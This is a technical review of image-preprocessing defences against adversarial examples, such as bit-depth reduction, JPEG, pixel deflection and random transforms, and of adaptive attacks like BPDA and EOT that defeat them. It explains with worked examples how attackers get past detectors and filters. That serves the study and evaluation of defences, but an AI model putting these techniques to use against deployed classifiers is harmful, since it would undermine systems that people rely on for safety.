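An attacker who suspects a filter can make an adversarial image harder to filter out by continuing to alter it after the label has changed. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested this on a detector that Xu and colleagues had built from several filters. The detector rejects a picture if filtering changes the classifier's output too much. Sharma and Chen used the Carlini-Wagner attack and changed only κ, the margin by which the wrong class must win, which they raised. They used 100 pictures from each collection and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

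| Pictures | κ | Attack success rate | Mean L2 size | Mean largest pixel change (0-to-1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 | 0.24 |

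Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, but the attack needed larger changes to get past the detector. On CIFAR-10, raising κ from 10 to 50 made the perturbation about five times as long, and the largest pixel change averaged 33 levels out of 255, four times the common budget of 8/255. BIM succeeded every time with smaller changes, the largest averaging about 18 levels. On MNIST, BIM also succeeded every time, but only with changes of 90% of the brightness range that visibly distorted the digits, so that result is weak evidence about the detector.

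In Sharma and Chen's experiment, higher confidence made adversarial images harder to stop, whereas Kurakin and colleagues found that confident BIM images were easier to undo. Kurakin and colleagues held the perturbation budget fixed and selected the images that happened to reach high confidence, while Sharma and Chen let the perturbation grow until it reached the confidence they wanted. Confidence by itself may be a poor guide to how well an adversarial image survives a filter, especially if the attacker obtained it without enlarging the perturbation.

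### Perturbations that survive disturbances

An attacker can also make a perturbation more durable without enlarging it. At each step, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replaced the gradient at the current image x with an average over m noisy copies of it:

G = (1/m) · Σ ∇J(x + ξᵢ)

Each ξᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 15 brightness levels. Averaging cancels the parts of the gradient that change erratically from one point to the next and keeps the parts that stay similar over a wider area. The attacker then takes an ordinary step along the sign of G.

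The adversarial images were made on one ImageNet network, DenseNet-121, and tested on another, ResNet-34. Both attacks had a perturbation limit of 15/255 and computed 100 gradients per image. The ordinary iterative attack took 100 small steps and fooled the second network 59.9% of the time. The averaged attack took five steps, averaging the gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image at each step, and succeeded 87.2% of the time. So the stronger attack can't be identified here from the perturbation limit or the number of steps.

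The averaged attack's images also had much lower destruction rates under rotation, Gaussian noise, blur and JPEG, although Wu and colleagues had prepared them only for Gaussian noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan found something similar on CIFAR-10 with an attack designed to survive Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise. They tested the images on six disturbances. Accuracy was 3% with the frequency filter, 23–25% with rounding, SVD compression or Gaussian noise, 39% with uniform noise, and 47% with Laplace noise. The attacker needed to know only that there was some disturbance, and knowing the exact filter allows still stronger attacks.

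### Accuracy at every budget

A single test measures a filter against one attack at one strength. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) recommend plotting accuracy across the whole range of attack strengths, or budgets (ε). To draw this curve, a tester searches for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each picture. Accuracy at a given ε is then the share of all pictures that the system labels correctly when clean and on which the attack succeeds only with a budget larger than ε.

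The linear classifier illustrates how the curve relates to the defence success rate. Its score falls by about 0.04 for each brightness level in the attack's budget. Suppose the margins of the test pictures are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the filter cancels half of each drop in score and does not harm clean pictures.

| Budget | Pictures flipped without the filter | Accuracy with the filter | Defence success rate |
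|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 32% | 84% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 64% | 68% | 50% |
| 12/255 | 96% | 52% | 50% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 36% | 36% |
| 25/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The filter is the same in every row. It doubles the budget the attacker needs for each picture, which stretches the curve to the right. The defence success rate does not show this doubling. It stays at 50% while accuracy falls from 84% to 52%, because the attack flips more pictures and the filter keeps repairing half of them. The success rate then drops to zero.

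Dong and colleagues tested JPEG filtering on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who approximated gradients through the filter. The filter raised the median budget BIM needed from 0.002 to 0.008 of the brightness range, a fourfold increase, but only from half a brightness level to two. At the usual budget of 8/255, accuracy with the filter was 3.2%. When they used BIM images computed on another network, JPEG lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 70.3% to 58.9%. This is probably because JPEG also lowered accuracy on clean images, from 92.6% to 80.9%, and these weaker attacks caused fewer errors for it to correct.

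Accuracy can also drop sharply once an attack is strong enough to push pixels across a filter's brightness cutoff. Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, turned every MNIST pixel above 30% brightness white and every other pixel black. Accuracy under FGSM was 91% at a low budget and 5% at a budget of 0.3, where the attacker can raise black background pixels to the cutoff. Xu and colleagues' similar filter still gave 92% under FGSM at that budget because its cutoff was 0.5. Goel's study is small and covers one simple network, but the drop follows from the arithmetic.

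The accuracy curves of two defences can cross as the attack budget increases. Dong and colleagues compared two networks trained on adversarial images by different methods. One was more accurate at a budget of 0.05 and the other at 0.15, so reporting only one budget could make either look better. They also recommend plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps or queries. Two defences may both end at zero accuracy, but one that takes 100 steps to break requires more work from the attacker than one that takes 10.

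*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) combines results across a range of attack strengths into one score. Using this score, it found that simple filters resist faint perturbations but not substantial ones. Only smoothing gave some protection against L2 attacks, and no filter was effective against L∞ attacks.

Even a full curve of success rate against attack strength applies only to the kind of perturbation and the set of images used to measure it. Yan, Deng and colleagues (*On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, 2021) added computer-generated textures to images, without using gradients, at a budget of about 12/255. Smoothing filters had no effect on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 one network reached about 86% accuracy with a bilateral filter. Yan and colleagues suspect that ImageNet is harder to defend because it has more classes. But one of their two textures was also ten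 times as coarse on ImageNet (a scale of 40 pixels instead of 4), which may explain part of the difference, since a small smoothing window removes only fine patterns.

A correctly measured curve of accuracy against attack budget must eventually reach zero. Once the budget is large enough to turn every picture grey, accuracy can be no better than guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. When the budget covers the full range of pixel values, the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with any other picture, including one that the filter and classifier together label "dog".

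If measured accuracy levels off above zero as the budget grows, the attack is failing to find adversarial images that exist. For example, FGSM's results on ImageNet were almost flat up to 32/255, but BIM did more damage at the same budgets. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the budget until the attack succeeds on every image. They also recommend checking that success rises with the budget and that iterative attacks beat single-step ones, because a failure of either check suggests a mistake in the test. For attacks with no limit on the perturbation, they advise reporting its size instead of a success rate. Xu and colleagues similarly object that the success rate of an earlier attack on their detector was little evidence about robustness, because the attacker could change any pixel by any amount.

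## How the filter's sensitivity parameter changes the success rate

Every filter has at least one sensitivity parameter, a setting that controls how much it changes the image. A stronger setting removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image itself. One filter can therefore have many defence success rates under the same attack, each with its own loss of classification accuracy on unattacked images.

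### The parameter in each kind of filter

| Filter | Sensitivity parameter | Stronger filtering means | Settings in published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-depth reduction | Bits kept per pixel value | Fewer | 1 to 5 |
| Mean or median filter | Window width | Wider | 2 or 3 pixels |
| JPEG | Quality | Lower | 75 or 23 |
| Total variation minimisation | Smoothing weight λ | Higher | 0.03 |
| Low-pass filter | Radius of the circle of frequencies kept | Smaller | 65 |
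| PCA on the whole picture | Patterns kept | Fewer | 36 |
| Pixel deflection | Pixels replaced | More | 10 to 10,000 |
| Progressive defence | Sensitive points replaced, d | More | 1 to 100 |

Some filters have several sensitivity parameters. Those of pixel deflection include a window width and a noise strength σ for its wavelet step. Generative models that rebuild the image also have a sensitivity parameter, usually the amount of noise they add first.

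### How many pixels a filter must restore

In the linear example, an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers the cat's score to −0.07. A filter that restored pixels to their exact original values would have to restore at least 228 of the 1,024 to get the label "cat" back.

At 16/255, the score falls to −0.39. Each restored pixel now adds twice as much, but the filter has more than five times as much to make up, and it needs at least 626 pixels. In general, the share of pixels it must restore is

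1 − ε₀/ε

where ε₀ is the smallest budget that changes the label, here about 6.2/255. The share is 22% at 8/255, 61% at 16/255 and about 80% at 32/255. A setting that works well against a weak attack can therefore fail completely against a stronger one.

Unequal weights help the filter if it picks the right pixels. When 50 heavy pixels account for half of the drop in score, restoring 20 of them is enough at 8/255, but a filter that picked pixels at random would need to restore about 197 on average. At 16/255, even a filter that chose perfectly would need to restore all 50 heavy pixels and 178 others.

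Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, attacked 10,000 ImageNet pictures on a ResNet-152 that labelled 79% of clean pictures correctly. They had the originals, so they could simulate perfect repair by deleting a random part of each perturbation without altering the picture itself. For FGSM with a budget of 8 brightness levels, deleting half of the perturbation barely changed accuracy, and deleting 80% raised it only from 11% to 17%.

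The linear model predicts this quite well. Leaving a perturbation of 8 levels on a fifth of the pixels should do as much harm as perturbing every pixel by 1.6 levels. Without any repair, the network's accuracy under FGSM was 16.4% at 1 level and 11% at 2 levels, so the model predicts an accuracy between 11% and 16%. Random repair is therefore nearly useless against a strong attack until it covers most of the picture. A filter that replaces a tenth of the pixels has to select them very well, or work by some means other than removing the perturbation.

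### The progressive defence at four settings

Wang and colleagues tested their filter with d at 1, 10, 50 and 100. The filter searches for the d pixels that most affect the current label and replaces each with the average of its neighbours. The table gives the defence success rate, in per cent, with a ResNet classifier.

| d | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, BIM | CIFAR-10, PGD | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, BIM | MNIST, PGD |
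|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.43 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 5.53 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 52.23 | 2.18 | 1.69 | 54.41 | 5.17 | 5.20 |
| 50 | 70.11 | 17.18 | 14.45 | 71.06 | 20.57 | 18.65 |
| 100 | 84.26 | 32.25 | 21.33 | 80.06 | 36.25 | 31.27 |

(The captions of all four MNIST tables give d as 100, but the text lists them in order from 1 to 100.)

Each rate is measured on 10,000 adversarial images, so chance can't explain the pattern. The pattern also holds for two older and simpler networks, AlexNet and LeNet. For a given attack and value of d, the three networks' rates differ by at most 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 points on MNIST.

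Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, most of the gain comes at small values of d. Raising d from 1 to 10 pixels adds about 5 percentage points to the success rate per extra pixel, while raising it from 50 to 100 adds about 0.3 per extra pixel. Against PGD, raising d from 1 to 10 adds almost nothing. The success rate was still rising at d = 100 under every attack, so the experiment doesn't show where it would peak.

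The filter does better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 in 35 of the 36 comparisons, which Wang and colleagues attribute to MNIST's simpler pictures. The exception is the ResNet under FGSM at d = 100, where the success rate is 80.06% on MNIST and 84.26% on CIFAR-10. Picture size may explain part of the difference, because 100 pixels make up 12.8% of an MNIST picture and 9.8% of a CIFAR-10 picture.

### Why the filter repaired more FGSM images

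Wang and colleagues explain both patterns by how likely the search is to find the "actual" sensitive points of the adversarial image. A larger d makes this more likely. They argue that the points are harder to find with BIM and PGD because these attacks make smaller perturbations.

This explanation doesn't fit FGSM, which changes almost every pixel by the same amount, so there is no small set of attacked pixels to find. The search also looks for pixels that can lower the probability of the current label, not for the perturbation. The success rate should depend instead on how confident the classifier is in the wrong label. Wang and colleagues don't report this confidence, or what happens when the filter replaces 100 random pixels instead of the sensitive ones. If random pixels worked as well, finding the sensitive ones would be unnecessary. In pixel deflection, choosing pixels with an activation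 map instead of at random changed the repair rate by at most about 3 percentage points.

The three attacks also differed in strength. Wang and colleagues ran FGSM with ε = 0.55 and BIM with ε = 0.03. For PGD they started at 0.03 and lowered ε in steps of 0.001, but they don't give the final value. The ε for FGSM is therefore at least 18 times the others, if all three are on the same scale. Since the type of attack and ε changed together, we can't tell from this experiment which made the difference.

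The paper doesn't state the pixel scale. It can't run from 0 to 255, because ε = 0.85 would then be less than one brightness level, and the paper reports that people could no longer recognise the pictures at that setting. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.55 allows each pixel to change by 140 brightness levels, enough to turn any picture grey. If it runs from −1 to 1, as in Wang and Yu's experiments, the change is 70 levels, still nearly nine times the usual limit of 8 levels (8/255).

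The attack also looks odd. Xu and colleagues fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 85% of pictures with an FGSM change of 0.016 on the 0-to-1 scale. Wang and colleagues changed the classification of only 1.3% of pictures at ε = 0.01 and needed ε = 0.55 to reach 82.79%. Differences between the networks are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Either this version of FGSM was unusually weak for its size, or its ε is on a different scale from the one other papers use.

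Taken at face value, the results conflict with most other evidence. In the linear example, a filter would have to restore 979 pixels at a budget of 0.55 and 191 at 0.03, so the FGSM images should have been much harder to repair. The BIM attack stopped as soon as the label was wrong, so almost any disturbance should repair the resulting image. Prakash and colleagues also stopped BIM at that point, and they repaired at least 79% of those images with 100 deflections, about 0.1% of the pixels. The progressive defence changed about 10% of the pixels but repaired only 32% of the images.

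Filters that change the whole picture mostly show the opposite order as well. When Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed adversarial images, those made with BIM lost their effect more often than those made with FGSM at the same budget. Niu and colleagues found the same order with JPEG compression. The table shows accuracy in per cent after compression.

| Attack | 1 level | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels |
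|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 59.9 | 46.4 | 30.9 | 22.3 |
| PGD | 63.7 | 56.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |

The progressive defence may still behave differently from the other filters, because it may interact with large FGSM perturbations in a way that a linear model does not capture. A test with equal budgets and the same stopping rule for every attack would show whether it does.

Most of the original images came from the classifier's training set. Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean images after filtering, or any test against an attacker who knows about the filter.

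### The comparison with other defences

At d = 100, the progressive defence has a success rate of 84.26% against FGSM, compared with 82.71% for the best of three other defences. Wang and colleagues report this lead as 2.45 points, but the difference is 1.55. Against PGD, the progressive defence has a success rate of 21.23% (21.33% in the earlier results), while the three rivals have 55.72%, 75.04% and 80.92%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger d would help. If each further pixel added as much as the last 50 did on average, the filter would need about 430 more pixels to match the best rival, and would then replace more than half of the picture.

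Two of the FGSM figures for the rival methods are accuracies from Wang and Yu, who computed the adversarial images on separately trained copies of their networks. One of the networks was trained on PGD images, and another, the "adversarial network", was trained against a network that generates perturbations. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Clean | FGSM from a copy of the undefended network | FGSM from a copy of the PGD-trained network |
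|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 91.59 | 67.99 | 77.13 |
| PGD-trained | 75.30 | 74.04 | 57.73 |
| Adversarial network | 91.08 | 81.74 | 77.23 |

Wang and colleagues took their figures from the last column, where the network with no defence scores 77.13%. The adversarial network scores almost the same, 77.23%, and the PGD-trained network scores much worse, 57.73%. The PGD-trained network does especially badly in this column because the attacker used a copy of it. Its accuracy was 74.04% on images from an undefended copy.

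The third competing method comes from *Adversarial Dual Network Learning With Randomized Image Transform for Restoring Attacked Images* (2020), which applies a random non-linear transformation to the image to break up the pattern of the perturbation. It is closer to a filter than the other two, but it was also tested on different adversarial images.

Later papers often repeat such figures without their context. *Ensemble Generative Cleaning with Feedback Loops for Defending Adversarial Attacks* (2020) repeats the 57.73% and 77.23% and correctly labels them as black-box accuracies, but it compares them with an undefended network that scores 63.21%. The adversarial network therefore seems to gain 14 points, whereas it gained 0.1 in the original experiment. Prakash and colleagues made a different mistake when they compared pixel deflection with feature squeezing. Their table of destruction rates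 lists 43.4% for the best combination of squeezing filters under FGSM, but in Xu and colleagues' paper this is the share of adversarial images that the detector caught, whatever label the classifier gave them after filtering.

### Stronger filtering and clean accuracy

Prakash and colleagues measured both sides of the trade-off by varying the number of pixels their filter replaced while keeping the window width at 10. The table shows the percentage accuracy for single runs on pictures the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack.

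| Deflections | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4 | 75.7 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 89.4 |
| 100 | 98.1 | 79.7 | 81.7 | 87.7 | 93.1 |
| 1,000 | 94.7 | 71.7 | 75.2 | 81.0 | 86.8 |
| 10,000 | 80.3 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 69.7 |

Raising the number of deflections from 10 to 100 lowers accuracy by 0.3 points on clean images and raises it by 4 points on FGSM images. If all errors are equally bad, the change is worthwhile when more than about 7% of incoming images are FGSM images. Beyond 100 deflections, accuracy falls on both clean and adversarial images because the filter destroys detail that the classifier needs to recognise them. These results hold only for an attacker who doesn't know about the filter. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) used knowledge of the filter to reduce accuracy with pixel deflection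 to 0%.

The window width matters less. With 100 deflections, widening the window from 10 to 100 lowered clean accuracy from 98.1% to 94.4% and accuracy under FGSM from 79.7% to 76.7%. A random pixel from further away is more likely to belong to a different object, so a wide window adds stronger noise without improving accuracy.

Xu and colleagues found steeper trade-offs with simpler filters. For each filter, the table shows the accuracy lost on clean images, in percentage points, and the average accuracy across all the attacks they ran, in per cent. Without a filter, average accuracy under attack was 2.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet.

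| Filter | CIFAR-10, clean cost | CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack | ImageNet, clean cost | ImageNet, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.3 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 30.6 |
| 4 bits | 1.7 | 44.8 | 1.7 | 52.1 |
| Non-local means | 3.7 | 53.0 | 4.3 | 57.1 |
| Median, 2 × 2 | 5.6 | 77.3 | 4.3 | 68.1 |
| Median, 3 × 3 | – | – | 7.6 | 67.2 |

Reducing the bit depth from 5 to 4 lowers accuracy on clean pictures by 1.4 points in both datasets and raises accuracy under attack by more than 20 points. Widening the median window from 2 to 3 pixels on ImageNet lowers clean accuracy by another 3.3 points and does not raise average accuracy under attack. The wider window raises accuracy from 22% to 33% under FGSM and from 28% to 41% under BIM, but lowers it under most of the other attacks. The best setting therefore depends on which attacks the defender expects.

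A better filter design can improve accuracy on both clean and adversarial images. Prakash and colleagues compared rules for setting the threshold in their wavelet step. A standard rule uses one threshold for the whole image, σ√(2 log N), where N is the number of pixels. For σ = 0.04 and a 224 × 224 image, this gives 0.19, which removes a good deal of real detail. They adopted a rule that sets a separate threshold for each band of detail, which raised clean accuracy from 96.1% to 98.9% and accuracy under FGSM from 63.8% to 81.5%.

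### Fixing the setting before the test

A researcher who tries many settings on the test pictures and reports the best one will overstate the success rate, even if all the settings are equally good. Suppose ten settings each repair 60% of adversarial images in the long run, and the researcher tests each on 100 images. Chance alone moves each measured rate by about 5 points, and the best of the ten will come out at about 67% on average. With 10,000 images, the best would be less than 1 point too high. (This assumes that the ten results are independent. Settings of one filter tend to fail on the same pictures, which makes the error smaller.)

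Choosing a different setting for each attack causes a larger error, and testing on more images doesn't remove it. In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet results, the best single filter averages 68.1% over nine attacks. Picking the best filter for each attack would raise the average to 72.0%, but a defender doesn't know which attack, if any, produced an image. Xu and colleagues call this kind of choice "unrealistically optimistic" when they report the best detector for each attack.

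Prakash and colleagues avoided both errors by tuning their filter on separate pictures and using the same settings against every attack, although their search had shown that different attacks favour different settings. Shaham and colleagues tuned their filters for grey-box attacks and don't mention using separate pictures to do it. Their 1,000 test pictures keep the error from chance small, but their results come from settings that suit those particular attacks.

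For the progressive defence, picking the best of four settings introduces negligible error, because there were 10,000 images and the differences between settings were large. The missing accuracy on clean images is a more serious problem. Choosing d by the defence success rate alone would favour raising it as long as the rate kept rising, even if the filter caused the classifier to misclassify many clean images.

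### Comparing filters at equal clean cost

A stronger setting can raise a filter's success rate but lower accuracy on clean images, so one filter can beat another simply because its designers accepted a larger loss of clean accuracy. To compare filters fairly, the tester first decides how many percentage points of clean accuracy the system may lose, then uses separate tuning images to find each filter's best setting within that limit. The tester then compares the filters' success rates on the test images.

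In Xu and colleagues' ImageNet results, the 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means both leave 65.4% accuracy on clean images, but average accuracy under attack is 68.1% with the median filter and 57.1% with non-local means. Most of this difference comes from two attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, which a median filter is well suited to remove. Without those two attacks, the averages are 63.3% and 60.6%.

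The best filter can depend on how much accuracy the system may lose. If the limit is 2 points on ImageNet, both smoothing filters exceed it at the settings tested, and 4-bit rounding is the best choice, with a success rate of 52.1%. If the limit is 5 points, the 2 × 2 median filter is best. On CIFAR-10, the median filter lowers accuracy by 5.6 points, so non-local means would be the best choice under a 5-point limit.

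A detector's success rate should likewise be reported with its false-alarm rate on clean images. Xu and colleagues set all their detectors to reject at most 5% of the clean calibration images. The table shows the percentage of successful adversarial images caught at that limit by detectors that use only bit-depth reduction.

| Bits kept | Threshold, CIFAR-10 | Detected, CIFAR-10 | Detected, ImageNet |
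|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9997 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 1.9967 | 2.2 | 29.3 |
| 3 | 1.7822 | 40.9 | 75.1 |
| 4 | 0.7930 | 44.6 | 66.4 |
| 5 | 0.3301 | 30.9 | 60.6 |

Reducing a colour image to 1 bit changes the classifier's output so much, even on clean images, that the threshold has to be set close to the maximum score of 2, and hardly any adversarial images exceed that threshold. With 5 bits, clean images barely change, but many perturbations survive. The best setting is 4 bits on CIFAR-10 and 3 bits on ImageNet.

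The accuracy a filter loses on clean images also depends on the classifier behind it. In Shaham and colleagues' tests, JPEG at quality 23 lowered clean accuracy by 7.3 points with Inception-v3 and 5.5 points with Inception-v4. Training the classifier on filtered images, as Guo and colleagues recommend, can reduce the loss much further. A strong setting that loses too much accuracy with an existing classifier may be acceptable with a retrained one, so a comparison at equal clean accuracy loss should retrain the classifier for every filter or for none. Retraining takes far more computation than changing a setting, and it isn't possible for a defender who can't alter the classifier.

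## Attacks computed through the filter

Guo and colleagues expected quilting and total variation minimisation to remain effective because attackers cannot compute gradients through them, and other designers of defences argued similarly. Testing that argument requires an adaptive attacker, who knows both the classifier h and the filter g and searches for an image x that fools the whole system h(g(x)).

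### From a missing gradient to a safe classifier

Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Attackers find adversarial images by following the gradient of the loss.
2. To get the gradient for h(g(x)), they have to backpropagate through g.
3. Backpropagation through g gives nothing useful, because g rounds values, switches between patches or makes random choices.
4. So attackers cannot find adversarial images for h(g(x)).
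5. So the filter makes the classifier safe.

Rounding blocks backpropagation because a tiny change to a pixel almost never alters its rounded value. The gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, which leaves FGSM and PGD without the gradient sign they use to change the image. But attackers do not always need this gradient. The one-pixel attack uses no gradients, and black-box attackers compute their images on a different network. An approximate gradient may also be good enough. Adversarial images might still exist even if every known attack failed to find them.

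The linear classifier shows that an attack can fool a filtered system even when the system's gradient is zero at practically every picture. FGSM, computed without the filter, lowered the cat's score to −0.07. Rounding every pixel to 3 bits leaves the score at about −0.07, so a picture within 8/255 of the original fools the filtered system.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences that deprive attackers of a useful gradient by design. They distinguish three causes and developed a way around each. A filter may have no correct gradient, as with rounding. It may be random, so that the gradient differs from one run to the next. Or it may require a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

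### The real filter forwards, a smooth substitute backwards

Backpropagation first runs the picture forwards through the system and then works backwards from the loss to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient it needs is

∇ₓJ(g(x), y) = (∂g/∂x)ᵀ · ∇_z J(z, y), at z = g(x)

The second factor is the classifier's ordinary gradient, computed at the filtered picture. Only the first factor causes trouble. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real filter forwards, but on the way back it replaces g with a smooth function that gives nearly the same output. A filter should return a picture close to the one it received, so the simplest substitute is the identity, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The formula then shrinks to

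∇ₓJ(g(x), y) ≈ ∇_z J(z, y), at z = g(x)

The attacker filters the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses it to change the unfiltered picture.

Take a picture of three pixels and a filter that rounds each brightness to the nearest multiple of 40. From the rounded values, the classifier computes the score s = z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − 60 and outputs "cat" if s is positive. The true gradient is zero, so PGD never moves. With the identity as substitute, the gradient of the score is (1, 1, −1), and the attacker darkens the first two pixels and brightens the third, here by 2 levels per step:

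| Step | Picture | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105, 90, 130 | 120, 80, 120 | 20 |
| 1 | 103, 88, 132 | 120, 80, 120 | 20 |
| 2 | 101, 86, 134 | 120, 80, 120 | 20 |
| 3 | 99, 84, 136 | 80, 80, 120 | −20 |

The first two steps have no apparent effect. Then the first pixel drops below 100, the filter amplifies a change of 6 levels to 40, and the label changes to "dog".

The substitute gradient is approximate, so the attack usually needs more steps than an ordinary one. It also needs the real filter in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used a substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

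The substitute can be a function other than the identity. Thermometer encoding, which is similar to rounding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 8/255, accuracy was 50% under the designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA. When the network was also trained on adversarial images, accuracy was 80% under the designers' attack and 30% under BPDA. The same kind of training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding made the network easier to attack.

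### Averaging over the filter's random choices

If the filter makes random choices θ, the gradient for one choice may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) draws m sets of choices at each step and averages their gradients:

G = (1/m) · Σ ∇ₓJ(g_θᵢ(x), y)

Wu and colleagues averaged over noise in a similar way, but without a particular filter in mind. Here the attacker averages over the filter's random variations, which produces a perturbation that works for most of them. If the filter is random and also cannot be differentiated, the attacker uses BPDA to compute each gradient in the average.

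Randomness can even help the attacker. Suppose the filter in the example rounds each brightness up or down at random, favoring the nearer multiple of 40. A brightness of 105 is five-eighths of the way from 80 to 120, so it becomes 120 with probability 5/8 and 80 with probability 3/8, and the average is exactly 105. The average score therefore equals the unfiltered picture's score of 5. It falls steadily as the pixels move, reaching −1 after the first step. The score varies a good deal between runs with three pixels, but far less with thousands, because most of the rounding errors cancel.

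A random filter also makes success harder to define. If an adversarial image fools the system in 60% of runs, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten runs, but has only a 0.6% chance of succeeding in all ten. A system that takes a majority vote over many runs will nearly always misclassify the image. For some random defences, *Obfuscated Gradients* counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that evaluations typically use 10 to 30 runs, and argues that the tester must average enough runs to approximate the system's long-run answer before declaring an attack successful.

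### The refutations of 2018

Athalye and colleagues matched their attack to each of Guo and colleagues' filters. EOT was enough for cropping and rescaling, and BPDA with the identity was enough for bit-depth reduction and JPEG, but total variation minimisation and quilting needed both. At a perturbation size of 0.01, a typical change of little more than one brightness level out of 255, the strongest filters had kept accuracy above 60%. The new attack reduced it to 0%, and the attacker could make the classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label every time.

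These filters were among nine defences at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed without mathematical proof that they resisted white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the six resized each picture at random and padded it with a border. Its designers had called an attack over many random patterns "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%. EOT reduced it to 0%. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both involved training the network on adversarial images, and the attacks did not disprove their designers' claims.

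Athalye and Carlini then attacked two more filters, including pixel deflection, in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. They used BPDA for the step that copies pixels and reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of 4/255. They also made the classifier assign a label of their choice to 97% of pictures, counting a picture only if it got that label in at least nine out of ten runs.

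The other was the guided denoiser of Liao, Liang and colleagues (*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, 2017), a neural network trained to clean a picture so that the classifier responds to it as it would to the original. It had won a competition on defences at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Because the denoiser is an ordinary network, gradients pass through it, so the attack needed neither BPDA nor EOT. PGD on the denoiser and classifier together cut accuracy to 0%. A learned filter also gives the attacker a second network to attack. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) found that such a filter can leave more noise in the picture than the attacker added.

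The progressive defence seems vulnerable to the same techniques. With d = 100, it leaves more than 90% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture unchanged, so the identity function approximates it closely, and EOT can handle its random search. The main obstacle is computation, which would make the attack slow but still feasible. One search can take 40,000 runs of the classifier, so an attack with 100 steps could need four million, or more than an hour per picture at 1,000 runs a second. Wang and colleagues' success rate of 84.26% therefore applies only to attackers who do not know about the filter.

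### A barrage of random filters

One reply was to add far more randomness. In 2019, Raff and colleagues proposed the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which applies several filters to each picture, chosen at random from a large collection, in a random order and with random settings. The collection has ten groups, and *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and changes of colour among them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences of k filters chosen from n as n!/(n − k)!. Choosing five filters from 25 gives 6,375,600 sequences, not counting the random settings.

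Raff and colleagues tested BaRT with BPDA and EOT combined, and reported 24 times the accuracy of earlier defences under attack. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) traced much of this result to a poor substitute in the backward pass, where Raff and colleagues had used a small network trained to imitate each filter. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence, since its code was not public, and attacked it on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

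| Gradient through the filters | All filters | Differentiable filters only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Trained imitations for most filters | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact gradient wherever one exists | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The imitations did worse than the identity, which treats the filters as absent. One reason is that each output pixel of the small networks depends only on input within about 11 pixels of it, so the networks cannot imitate a crop that moves parts of the picture much further. They were also trained only on unfiltered pictures, whereas in the attack most of them receive pictures that other filters have already changed. And when several filters are used in a row, their gradients are multiplied together, so one bad gradient can spoil the result.

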